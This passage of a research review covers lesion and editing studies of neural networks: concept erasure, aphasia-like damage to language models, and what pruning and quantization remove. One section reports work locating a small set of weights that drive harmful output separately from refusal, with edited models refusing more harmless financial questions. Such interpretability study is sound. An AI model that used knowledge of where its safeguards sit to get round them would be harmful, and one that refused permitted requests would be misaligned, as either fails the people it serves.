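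### Erasing a concept and mapping the side effects

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) tried to erase concepts narrower than broad abilities such as common sense, including golf, Harry Potter and uranium. Their method, PISCES, works on the MLP blocks, where each neuron adds its own vector (a list of numbers) to the output. One vector can mix several concepts, so they split the vectors into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activity as a combination of a few directions from a large collection.

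To erase the culture of Greece, for example, they looked for features that promote words such as "Greek" and "Athens". They then found the neurons whose vectors contained those features most strongly, set these features to large negative values and put the edited vectors back into the model. They did this for 11 concepts in two models. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept, averaged over the concepts.

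| Questions about | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The erased concept | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Similar topics | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 97.2% | 99.4% |

The losses are graded, as we would expect if related concepts share some parts of the network. The different test formats exaggerate the gap between similar topics and general knowledge, but probably not by much. If Gemma had originally scored 57 per cent on MMLU, correcting for guesses would raise its loss from about 3 to 5 per cent, still far below the 16 per cent it lost on similar topics. Much of the erased knowledge returned after further training on related text, so the method may only suppress a concept rather than erase it.

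Some of the wrong answers also suggest that related concepts are close together in the model. When Gemma had lost the concept of golf, it answered a question about where on the course the ball must be sunk by referring to the pocket of a pool table. When it had lost the concept of Ireland, it named the Beatles as the best-selling band "in the country of the UK". Rogers and colleagues' damaged network made similar mistakes when it called one animal by another's name.

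The results behind these averages varied widely between concepts. Gemma kept 94 per cent of its accuracy on similar topics after losing baseball, but only 65 per cent after losing guns and 63 per cent after losing cannabis. Perhaps guns and cannabis share more components with similar topics. But the edits also differed in size, from four features for ancient Rome to 17 for guns, and the model tended to keep less general knowledge when more features were edited (correlation −0.64). The size of the edit can't be the whole explanation, since baseball and cannabis each had 13 features. The questions about similar topics, which a language model wrote separately for each concept, may also have been closer to the target for some concepts than for others.

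A table of collateral loss, with one row for each erased concept and one column for each concept tested afterwards, would help to separate these explanations. If golf and baseball share parts of the network, erasing either should harm the other more than it harms uranium. If erasing one does much more harm to the other than the reverse, one concept may depend on something the other doesn't need, or one edit may have been larger. Subtracting the row and column averages would remove the effects of large edits and fragile concepts. With 11 concepts, the table would have 110 entries for the effect of erasing one concept on another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report one figure per concept for all similar topics together, which doesn't show which concepts share parts.

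Such a map also requires edits that nobody has tuned to spare related concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 100 settings for each concept and kept the one that best combined erasing the target with preserving everything else, including similar topics. This suits a practical tool, but it makes concepts look more separate than they would after an untuned edit. Making features strongly negative may also push the model away from a topic rather than only remove information about it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retested the method on eight concepts. It describes the method as designed to suppress a model's generation of a concept and finds it strongest on open-ended questions.

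### Harmful content and other abilities

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a network has some common machinery for producing harmful content, even on subjects as different as malware and hate speech. In three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, removing between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of the weights (about 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model) sharply reduced harmful answers and left most other abilities nearly intact.

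Orgad and colleagues found that weights identified from one kind of harm also mattered for other kinds. Removing the weights identified from malware, for example, reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The affected models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, so they had not lost the concept of harm. The researchers also found a double dissociation between producing harmful content and refusing to produce it.

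The separation was not perfect. Among the general abilities, following instructions suffered most, and the models refused more harmless questions about financial advice. This suggests that the shared machinery may partly concern what a model has learned to refuse, which is not quite the same as what is harmful. The weights were also not a complete module, since the model collapsed when Orgad and colleagues removed all the others. They would expect this if producing harmful text also requires general language skills.

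Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, seems to have created much of the separation. The separation was stronger in aligned models than in versions that had only learned to predict text. Across saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, it emerged gradually, especially once training used people's or models' preferences between answers. A selective loss can therefore reflect a division that later training introduced, even if the original knowledge had none. Orgad and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the effect of alignment from that of more training in general.

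### What a selective edit can prove

SCALPEL, concept erasure and the work on harmful content all search for damage that harms the target and spares everything else. A successful search shows that such damage is possible, but not that the network already separated the target from everything else.

The earlier network with four living things groups the canary with the salmon and the oak with the rose. Cutting the weights from the canary and salmon input neurons removes both animals and leaves the plants untouched. Cutting the weights from the canary and oak input neurons removes those two and leaves the salmon and rose untouched, with a change of the same size and rank, even though the network doesn't group the canary with the oak.

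In large models, there are far more ways to worsen chosen answers while sparing the others. A small change to the weights alters each answer roughly in proportion, so when there are many more adjustable numbers than answers, some combination of changes will usually have this effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, a rank-2 change to all the attention and MLP matrices has about 1.4 million adjustable numbers, whereas Fu and colleagues had at most 320 training examples per task. The penalties and the separate test questions make an arbitrary solution less likely but don't rule it out. Zhou and colleagues removed one existing neuron at a time, which gave them much less freedom, so the selective losses they found are better evidence about how the network was organised.

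The same problem affects edits that repair a model. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reduced loops by changing selected neurons or larger parts of the models, but different models needed different changes. The paper doesn't claim to have found a complete or unique circuit.

The most direct control is to try to remove a random set of items. After removing birds, a researcher could use the same method on a mixture of birds, tools and fruits matched to the birds in difficulty and frequency. If the mixture can be removed just as cleanly, the clean removal of birds is not evidence of a concept of birds. If removing the mixture takes a much larger edit or does more harm elsewhere, the birds probably did have something in common inside the network. Orgad and colleagues made a related comparison and found that their method could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities,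 so it doesn't produce a selective loss for every target. But factual knowledge is a much broader target than one kind of harm, so this is a less exact control than a matched random set.

Zhou and colleagues' results would benefit from the same check. When they repeatedly removed whichever neuron most harmed a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random neurons made a negligible difference. But neurons chosen for the harm they do will nearly always do more damage than random ones. A stricter test would choose neurons in the same way to harm a random collection of pictures, then compare how many removals it takes to do the same damage.

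Comparison with random removal is still a useful minimum test, and some targeted lesions fail it. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) removed neurons it had linked to grammar and compared the results with five random selections. Removing the chosen attention and MLP neurons together lowered accuracy on a grammar test by about 3 points. But removing chosen parts of the model's hidden states caused a loss "virtually indistinguishable" from that caused by removing random parts. For harmful content, Orgad and colleagues removed random weights of similar size to the chosen ones, and also the weights ranked just below them. Neither reproduced the effect of removing the chosen weights.

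Held-out tasks are most informative when the edit is trained neither to damage nor to preserve them. Suppose a researcher trains an edit to remove knowledge of robins and uses only text about cooking and football to preserve other knowledge. If performance then drops more on questions about owls than on equally hard questions about hammers, the edit's objective can't explain the difference, and machinery shared between robins and owls is a good candidate. If the researcher had also trained the edit to preserve knowledge of owls, its survival would be little evidence against shared machinery, because an edit that removes robins but spares owls might exist even in a network where birds share much of their machinery.

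It also helps to repeat the search from different random starting points. If each run changes different weights but removes the concept of birds equally well, none of those sets of weights can be the only place where the network stores it. If the runs also harm the same neighbouring concepts, that pattern is more likely to come from the network than from one particular edit. Results can also be compared across separately trained networks. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of their place classifier and used three to learn how to predict, from a neuron's responses, which class is harmed most when that neuron is removed. In the other two copies, the prediction was right for about 39 per cent of neurons, compared with 0.3 per cent for random guesses among 365 classes. Fu and colleagues removed common sense from six language models, with falls of 10 to 38 points, but those figures don't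 show whether the same other abilities declined in each model.

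## Damaging language models and scoring them as aphasia patients

Roll and colleagues asked a small language model, Gemma 3, to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl. After they removed one attention matrix from the middle of the network, the model repeated one correct sentence over and over. After they removed a feed-forward matrix from the first layer, it wrote "the" repeatedly. When they instead removed a feed-forward matrix a few layers later, it wrote grammatical but empty sentences such as "The boy has a thing." An accuracy test would probably mark all three answers as failures without distinguishing between them. Clinicians have long recorded such differences in people with aphasia, and several research groups have borrowed their methods to study damaged language models.

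### Aphasia and its symptoms

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. Clinicians identify its type by checking whether the patient speaks fluently, understands speech and can repeat what others say. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in short phrases, often without function words such as "the" or endings such as "-ed", but they understand speech relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak easily, but their speech has little content and contains wrong words and sounds, and they understand speech poorly. People with anomic aphasia, usually the mildest type, mainly have trouble finding words, and people with conduction aphasia have particular trouble repeating what others say.

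These types are rough groupings, and patients with the same diagnosis can have quite different symptoms. Roll and colleagues therefore scored each symptom separately. They used the Text Aphasia Battery, a test that they and others had developed for models that handle only text. Its tasks include writing connected text ("Describe a happy childhood memory"), answering questions about words and sentences ("Are babies watched by babysitters?") and repeating a phrase exactly. An automatic scorer marks each answer for 21 symptoms in five groups:

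- semantic, such as unclear meaning
- syntactic, such as missing function words
- phonological, such as distorted words
- fluency, such as false starts
- other, which covers repetition, stock phrases and wandering off topic

A lesion's loss profile is the share of answers that show each symptom. The clinical names of the symptoms describe only the model's text. For example, a "phonological" symptom means that the model wrote a malformed word, not that it had trouble planning speech sounds.

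### Reports of human-like aphasia

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, reported that lesions could make a model's language resemble particular types of aphasia. According to *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, they zeroed the 1 per cent of weights in a matrix with the largest values of

|w × ∂L/∂w|,

where L is the model's error on stories told by healthy people. This estimates how much the error would change without the weight w. They then assigned each lesion to the group of patients whose transcripts the model's answer most resembled. The weakness of this procedure is that some group is always the closest, even to nonsense. Experts who read outputs produced with this method judged them to be "model scrambles", meaning machine failures such as stray brackets and endless loops.

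*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, a 2026 study by a different Wang and colleagues, is stronger evidence because random lesions of the same size left the model largely coherent. But for the targeted lesions, the researchers chose units that were linked to a type of aphasia. The study therefore shows that a model can lose language in a way that resembles aphasia, but not that most damage has this effect.

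Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared a damaged model with patients whose brain injuries they had mapped. Two of the researchers part-own companies that hold patents on the technology. They damaged LLaVA, a model with 13 billion weights and 40 layers, by adding noise to the weights of one layer at a time. The damaged models then named pictures and took a short clinical test of sentence completion and simple questions. A program classified each answer as correct or as one of six kinds of error. For a picture of a sheep, "goat" is a semantic error and "sheeb" is a phonemic one.

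To compare the model with patients, the researchers fitted equations that predict the damage to 24 brain regions from how often a patient makes each kind of error. They used data from 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for the sentence test. For patients left out of the fitting, the equations explained at most 26 per cent of the variation in damage to any region. The researchers then put the model's errors into the equations to get a predicted brain injury for the model. They also averaged the real injuries of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and checked whether the predicted injury correlated better with this average than with the average for five random patients.

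The correlation was higher than chance for 67.1 per cent of the lesions in picture naming and 68.3 per cent in the sentence test. The improvement was usually small, averaging 0.013 in picture naming and 0.071 in the sentence test. The median gain in naming was larger, at 0.073, so some lesions must have matched much worse than chance and pulled the average down.

Even a large gain would be only weak evidence of how the model organises language, because the procedure mostly tests whether errors predict injuries in people. Given a made-up error profile, with 30 per cent semantic errors and 20 per cent missing answers, the equations would return roughly the typical injury of patients who make such errors, and the five closest patients would tend to have that injury too. A better control would put made-up profiles through the same steps and check whether the damaged models match patients any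 better than those profiles do.

The same problem affects another of their findings. The predicted injury was greater in brain regions that handle meaning when a model made mostly semantic errors, and greater in regions that handle speech sounds when it made mostly phonemic errors. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may come from the patients' data rather than the model.

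The semantic errors, such as answering "goat" for a sheep, are more relevant to how a network organises concepts. They were most common when the noise affected layers 8 to 20. But unrelated answers were also common at moderate damage, so interpreting the semantic errors requires knowing how often a randomly chosen wrong word would count as semantically related.

### A survey of lesions in five small models

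Roll and colleagues took five models with about a billion weights each and damaged each of seven matrices in every layer, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part, at four levels of severity. They did not try to find lesions that resembled a particular disorder. The lesioned models produced 112,426 scored outputs, or 44,527 after the researchers removed repeats of the same lesion and prompt.

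To compare attention and feed-forward damage, they matched lesions in the same model, in the same layer and at the same severity. They then calculated

distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₁²),

where each d is the difference in how often one of the 21 symptoms occurred. The distance was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. Squares are never negative, so even random variation would give a distance above zero. In a test that randomly reversed the direction of the differences, however, a distance this large was very unlikely (p = 0.0004). With complete removal of the matrices, it rose to 8.05 points.

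Unclear meaning showed the largest difference of any symptom, at 2.72 points. It was more common after feed-forward damage, as were stock phrases and drifting off topic. The total distance was about as large as the effect of moving from one level of severity to the next (3.68 points). Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division into feed-forward and attention matrices gave the largest distance. The difference is consistent on average, but it reveals little about any one lesion. A classifier that saw the symptoms of a single lesion could tell the two kinds apart only 55 to 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

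The models differed much more from people. Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 speech samples from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Five-sixths of the samples came from people with aphasia.

| Symptom | People | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

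Symptoms also clustered in people but rarely in models. Speech-language experts had labelled a smaller set of 561 texts by hand, 306 from people and 255 from models. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three pairs in the models' texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted a rule for one of the classical types of aphasia, but none of the models' texts did.

Roll and colleagues found the closest resemblance between people with anomic aphasia and models with damage to the attention key matrix. Their symptom profiles had a similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same pattern. But healthy speakers' profile had a similarity of 0.70 to that of the same damaged models, so much of the match may have nothing to do with aphasia.

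### A search for lesions that imitate a patient

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports the opposite experiment, in which the researchers looked for damage that would make a model sound like a particular kind of patient. They trained a classifier on 2,584 transcripts of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, along with 259 broken outputs from two models. The classifier sorts text into healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, anomic or conduction aphasia, and broken model output.

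Their search method, called CLAMP, uses the classifier to choose which attention heads to silence:

1. Silence each head on its own, let the model answer the prompt, and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier gives to the target type.
2. Silence the top-ranked heads together, adding more until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore any heads that are not needed to keep the probability above 0.5.

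CLAMP reached its target in 38 of 42 settings, covering seven models, the two prompts and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any kind). In the other four, the model produced scrambles. The method of Wang, Fan and colleagues reached the target in only two settings. This comparison favours CLAMP, because the same classifier guided its search and scored the results. But human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the lesioned models' answers. In one model with 13 billion weights, silencing 101 of the 1,600 heads reduced its version of the Cinderella story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The model still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story.

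The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped substantially. For the same model and prompt, a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one. If silencing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

The lesions also rarely produced the same type of aphasia on other prompts. The researchers gave the models the other narrative task and five prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, and only one of 184 scored answers showed the type that the lesion had produced before. The lesions still impaired the models, which answered a median of 4 out of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 when intact.

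Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to an intact model's activations, gave more consistent types. The researchers calculated the average activations while a model read transcripts of people with Broca's aphasia, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to one layer. On new prompts, experts labelled 44 of 76 answers Broca-like, compared with 13 of 77 when the researchers steered towards Wernicke's aphasia. The models therefore represent something general about how Broca's aphasia appears in text. However, this may be knowledge of a writing style, which a model could imitate without losing any ability.

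### What damage usually does and what some damage can do

The results of Roll and colleagues and those of the CLAMP search could both be true of the same model. Suppose one lesion in 100 makes a model's answer look like Broca's aphasia. Such lesions would be rare in a survey, but a search that tried 300 lesions at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. CLAMP first tries every head, a total of 1,024 lesions in a model such as Llama-2-7B, and then uses the results to choose combinations.

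Some lesions might still produce the classical aphasia types, even though none appeared among the 255 model texts. If those texts were a random sample of what lesioned models write, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. Roll and colleagues' main survey also damaged only one matrix in one layer at a time, while CLAMP could combine heads from the whole network, so the survey included no lesion like the one with 101 heads.

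Predicting what will happen when a model breaks requires a survey, preferably of the kind of damage that is likely to occur, while a search can show whether a particular failure is possible at all. To show that a set of heads supports grammar, though, a search would have to find damage that breaks grammar in every text the model writes. CLAMP's lesions mostly broke it only in the one answer used to select them. Like the trained edits in the previous section, the search had a great deal of freedom. With more than 1,000 heads to combine, it could find a set that pushed a single answer over the classifier's threshold.

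Restoring parts of the lesion also suggests that the Broca-like and Wernicke-like answers depend on an exact combination of damage. For a median of 83 per cent of a lesion's heads, restoring that head alone while the model read the prompt made the answer miss its target. The classifier labelled 80 per cent of these answers as scrambles and only 13 per cent as healthy. If each head had contributed to grammar, restoring one should have moved the answer closer to healthy speech.

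Fridriksson and colleagues' study combines features of both approaches. They used a regular grid of lesions, as in a survey, but then picked the five most similar patients for each lesion. These matches show that some patients make errors in similar proportions to the model, but not that the model's errors are typical of patients. Phonemic errors, for instance, were much rarer in the model than in patients. The researchers suggest this is because language models work with whole words and large pieces of words, so they never have to assemble a word from its sounds.

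### Loops, discarded answers and automatic scorers

The studies also score badly broken output differently. If a model answers "the the the", the Text Aphasia Battery records symptoms of repetition. The CLAMP classifier would probably label the answer a scramble, which counts as a failed search. In the sentence test, Fridriksson and colleagues kept only the first word of an answer, so "the" would probably count as an unrelated word. The same lesion could therefore produce results unlike any patient's in one study and fairly human results in another.

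Loops are a particular problem because undamaged models produce them too. Roll and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next token, which encourages repetition. In connected text, the average rate of symptoms in the "other" group was 32.3 per cent for intact models and 33.4 per cent for lesioned ones, so the damage did not cause most of the repetition and wandering that distinguished the models from people. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes the same problem. Without a penalty on repeated words, some intact models looped so badly that the classifier was up to 99 per cent sure their answers were scrambles. The researchers therefore applied the penalty to the two narrative tasks and other connected text, but not to the short questions, some of which ask the model to repeat a phrase.

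Loops account for only part of the difference between attention and feed-forward lesions. When Roll and colleagues ignored symptoms of repetition, stock phrases and wandering, the distance between the two kinds of lesion fell from 3.73 to 3.20 points. When they discarded every output with one of those symptoms, it was 2.65. Subtracting the intact models' symptoms left a similar contrast. The resemblance to people with aphasia was less robust. With ordinary settings, the patterns of which symptoms occurred together in models and in people were modestly correlated (0.37). When the models chose words with some randomness and a penalty on repetition, the correlation was 0.04.

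Fridriksson and colleagues describe 7,200 lesioned versions of the model, although 360 of these had a noise level of zero and so no damage. They discarded lesions that caused almost no errors, left more than 95 per cent of answers missing, or produced errors concentrated in a single category. They analysed 1,987 error profiles for picture naming and 2,228 for the sentence test, which are 28 and 31 per cent of the total if both tests started with all 7,200 versions. The figures of 67.1 and 68.3 per cent apply only to these selected lesions.

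Removing models that rarely failed or rarely answered is reasonable, because they give little to compare. The rule about a single category is harder to defend, because it would also remove a lesion that caused only semantic errors, and such a selective loss would be among the most interesting results.

Automatic scoring adds another source of error, and its reliability varied widely. The program used by Fridriksson and colleagues follows fixed rules and agreed with human raters more than 97 per cent of the time. Roll and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge symptoms. When they rescored 300 outputs with another model, Gemma 4, the two agreed on 93.6 per cent of the marks. But most symptoms are absent from most answers, so two scorers who rarely marked anything would agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.455 on a scale where 0 is chance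 agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a third model, from the Qwen family, it was only 0.026.

Gemini's and Gemma's scores both differed between damage to the key matrix and damage to feed-forward matrices, but the two sets of scores tended to conflict on which symptoms were more common after which lesion. Claims about single symptoms, such as vaguer answers after feed-forward damage, are therefore much weaker than the claim that the two kinds of lesion differ. The broader claim also has some support from simple counts, such as the share of letters and of repeated words, which separated the two kinds of lesion without a scorer.

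The CLAMP classifier is weak at recognising Wernicke's aphasia, for which it had only 94 training transcripts. Among test transcripts with no duplicate in the training data, it recognised 38 per cent of those from Wernicke's patients, compared with 81 per cent for Broca's. About nine in ten human test transcripts came from speakers who also appeared in the training data, so the classifier may do worse on new speakers.

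### Thousands of lesions in a few models

The very small p-values in these studies can make the evidence look stronger than it is. For picture naming, Fridriksson and colleagues report a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that so many of the 1,987 lesions would beat the random baseline by chance. This calculation treats every lesion as an independent test, but all the lesions damaged the same model, and many differed only by a little more noise or a few more units in the same layer. Every comparison also used the same pictures and patients.

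If the lesions carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, for example one per layer, the same success rate would mean about 27 successes out of 40. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 2 per cent of the time, so the result would still be some evidence, but not overwhelming. The true number of independent tests is unknown.

Another problem is that the sentence test has only ten items, so many lesions must produce the same number of errors of each kind. The equations then predict the same brain injury for all of these lesions, and the procedure picks the same five patients. The analysis counts each lesion separately, even though the repeats add no new information.

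Roll and colleagues checked how far their result depended on what they counted as one observation. When they used 360 combinations of model, layer and severity, the p-value was 0.0004. It rose to 0.091 when they treated each of the five models as one observation, and to 0.333 with the three model families. A test of this kind can't give a p-value below about 0.06 with five observations or 0.25 with three, so the higher values are not evidence against the difference. All five models differed in broadly the same direction. The result is therefore fairly secure for these models, but there are too few of them to establish it for language models in general.

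CLAMP's 42 settings overlap as well. The classifier's probability for aphasia of any kind is the sum of its probabilities for the separate types, so a lesion that passes the threshold for Broca's aphasia also passes the one for aphasia of any kind. Success on the Broca's target therefore almost guarantees success on the general one. Four of the seven models are also different sizes of the same model, Pythia.

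### Early, middle and late layers

If damage at different depths caused consistently different symptoms, this would suggest that models process language in stages. The studies have conflicting results on whether it does. The table includes *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), by Yang and colleagues. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* summarises that paper's findings on depth.

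| Study | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll and colleagues | Missing function words, short answers, unclear meaning, invented words | Distorted words and false starts, most common near 60 per cent of the depth | Almost no effect after about 70 per cent |
| Fridriksson and colleagues | Little effect in layers 1 to 5 of 40 | Semantic errors, most common in layers 8 to 20 | – |
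| Yang and colleagues | No answer at all | Semantic errors | Invented words |

The studies partly agree on where damage causes semantic symptoms. In one, they came from damage to layers 8 to 20 of 40, a fifth to half of the way through the network, and Roll and colleagues also found them mostly in the first half. But damage to the earliest layers was the most harmful in two of the studies and among the least harmful in the third. Invented words came from damage to early layers in one study and to late layers in another.

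The difference in tasks may explain part of this. Naming a picture takes one word, and damage near the output could distort that word after the model has identified the object. When the model writes several sentences, an early fault has more chances to spread because its mistakes become part of its input. Roll and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why distorted words and false starts peaked later than semantic symptoms, which is that later layers may turn meaning into specific text.

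When plotting depth, Roll and colleagues rescaled each symptom separately so that its highest point always had the same value. This also makes some peaks look more important than they are. On average, a phonological symptom appeared in only 0.2 per cent of the models' outputs, so its peak depends on few examples. Roll and colleagues treat the results on depth as exploratory.

The effect of damaging a single layer also seems to depend on the size of the model. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after ablating parts of single layers in a Qwen model with seven billion weights, which suggests that larger models have more redundancy. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so later layers can still use what the other layers have added. Symptoms appeared when the researchers damaged several layers at once. Removing a quarter of the weights from one kind of feed-forward matrix led to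 repetition loops in 41 per cent of answers, compared with 2 per cent after the same damage to the key matrices. But this test covered only 12 conditions.

Size may not be the only reason, because the Qwen model had also been trained to follow instructions. Among the smaller models, such training reduced the number of symptoms after lesions by 81 per cent. A version of the model with three billion weights, also trained to follow instructions, still lost 52.5 points of accuracy on a grammar test when three-quarters of a feed-forward matrix in an early layer was removed. Similar damage to the key matrix had little effect.

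The even larger model in Fridriksson and colleagues' study did make many errors after damage to single layers, probably because noise is more harmful than removal. A removed matrix adds nothing to the residual stream. The strongest noise they describe, with a standard deviation of 1.9, makes the affected weights about twice as large on average (√(1 + 1.9²) ≈ 2.1) and changes the sign of many. The layer then passes a strong, misleading signal to later layers, which may make a large model fail even if it could do without most of what that layer normally contributes.

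## Finding what pruning and quantization remove

The lesions in the previous section were meant to cause symptoms. Engineers who compress a network try to avoid them, so they remove the weights that seem to matter least. If the network still loses some abilities, those abilities probably depended on weights that looked unimportant.

### How compression changes a network

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that a small weight hardly affects the next neuron. This assumption can fail, because a weight of 0.1 on an activation of 20 contributes more than a weight of 0.5 on an activation of 1. Methods such as Wanda therefore run sample text through the model and consider its activations as well as its weights.

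Quantization limits each weight to 256 possible values at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. If those values are spaced evenly from −1 to 1, rounding changes a weight by at most 0.004 at 8 bits and 0.07 at 4 bits.

Layer removal deletes whole layers and feeds the output of the layer before the gap into the layer after it. If the deleted layers added little to the residual stream, the layer after the gap receives almost the same input as before.

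Any of these methods can do concentrated harm that barely changes the average score, as removing a single neuron did in Zhou and colleagues' place classifier.

### Images on which compressed networks disagree

Sara Hooker and colleagues looked for such concentrated losses in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). Networks trained from different random weights disagree on some images even without compression, so the researchers trained 30 networks for each level of pruning and compared them with 30 uncompressed ones. Their main test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

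For each class in each network, they calculated

class accuracy − overall accuracy,

which allows for the general decline. They counted a class as affected if the average of this difference changed between the two groups of networks, with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

An image is a "pruning identified exemplar" if the compressed networks' most common answer for it differs from that of the uncompressed networks, regardless of which answer is right.

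| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected | Exemplars among 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit rounding | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit rounding of weights | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit rounding throughout | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

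With 1,000 classes and a 5 per cent threshold, about 50 would count as affected by chance, so the 58 for 16-bit rounding are not evidence that it harms classes unevenly. The exemplar counts also need a baseline, because 16-bit rounding produced more exemplars than removing 30 per cent of the weights, even though it barely changed accuracy. If each group of networks was trained separately, as the paper's description suggests, roughly 2,000 disagreements may be normal between any two groups of 30. Comparing two uncompressed groups would settle this. Heavy pruning clearly affects more classes and produces more exemplars than these baselines.

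Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning, comparing the 119 classes affected by 8-bit rounding with the 637 affected by pruning 90 per cent of the weights. But pruning that much also lowered overall accuracy far more. Pruning 30 per cent of the weights gave the same accuracy as 8-bit rounding, 76.46 per cent, and affected only 68 classes. Their table therefore provides no evidence that quantization does less uneven harm when overall accuracy is the same.

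### Related images or hard ones

To find out what the exemplars had in common, 85 volunteers described 1,230 images without knowing which were exemplars.

| Property of the image | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Its label is close in meaning to other classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| It contains several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Its label is wrong or inadequate | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| It is a painting, cartoon or sculpture | 5.8% | 3.4% |
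| It is blurred, overprinted or otherwise corrupted | 13.7% | 14.4% |

We can't learn anything about a network's concepts from pictures that are mislabeled or contain several objects. If a photograph contains both a canoe and a paddle, either answer is reasonable, and a slight change in the network can switch its answer from one to the other.

The largest difference concerns images, such as those of crabs, that could belong to either of two similar species. Jarvis and colleagues' network also lost fine distinctions first when it relearned as it shrank, and Hooker and colleagues' networks were still learning when they were pruned, too. But similar classes are harder to tell apart, so the loss could reflect either the structure of the networks' concepts or the difficulty of the distinctions.

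The definition of an exemplar also favours hard images. If uncompressed networks split 16 to 14 between two answers, two changed votes reverse the majority, whereas a 29 to 1 split takes 15. Images with close votes are therefore much more likely to become exemplars, and a close vote means that many networks were wrong from the start. When the task was to decide whether a celebrity is blond, which has only two answers, uncompressed networks scored about 50 per cent on the exemplars from 90 per cent pruning, as expected if they were evenly divided on those images. On the ImageNet exemplars they scored 39.8 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent overall.

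The same reasoning applies to whole groups of items with small margins between the chosen answer and the runner-up. Suppose compression changes every margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. An answer with a margin of 1 has a 16 per cent chance of changing, and one with a margin of 3 has a 0.1 per cent chance. If the standard deviation is 2, the chances are 31 and 7 per cent. Answers in a group with small margins will therefore change first under any kind of compression, whether the group consists of birds or of badly lit photographs. Wang and Bagci's results suggest that this explains much of the order in which language models lose short answers.

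Compressed networks also handle altered pictures less well. Pruning 90 per cent of the weights cut accuracy by 8 per cent of its original value on pictures with changed brightness, but by 40 per cent on pictures with one kind of random noise. The noise alone cut the uncompressed networks' accuracy to 42 per cent, so it probably left many answers with small margins even before pruning.

### Memorised text and the curvature of the error

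Language models can recite some passages from their training data word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, looked for the weights behind this recitation, removed them, and recorded which other abilities declined.

Their method depends on how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change. For a small step in some direction, the rise is roughly

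½ × curvature × (size of step)².

For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change to the right weights ruins the recitation. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that when curvature is averaged over many texts, it is high for shared mechanisms, because so many texts depend on them, and low for memorised passages and other rarely used patterns. For example, if a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 1,000 and none for the others, its average is only 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1.

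Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, it works as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each token, record the list a of activations entering the matrix and the list g of gradients at its output, which give how the error would respond if each output changed.
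2. Average the products of these lists to get A = mean(aaᵀ) and G = mean(ggᵀ).
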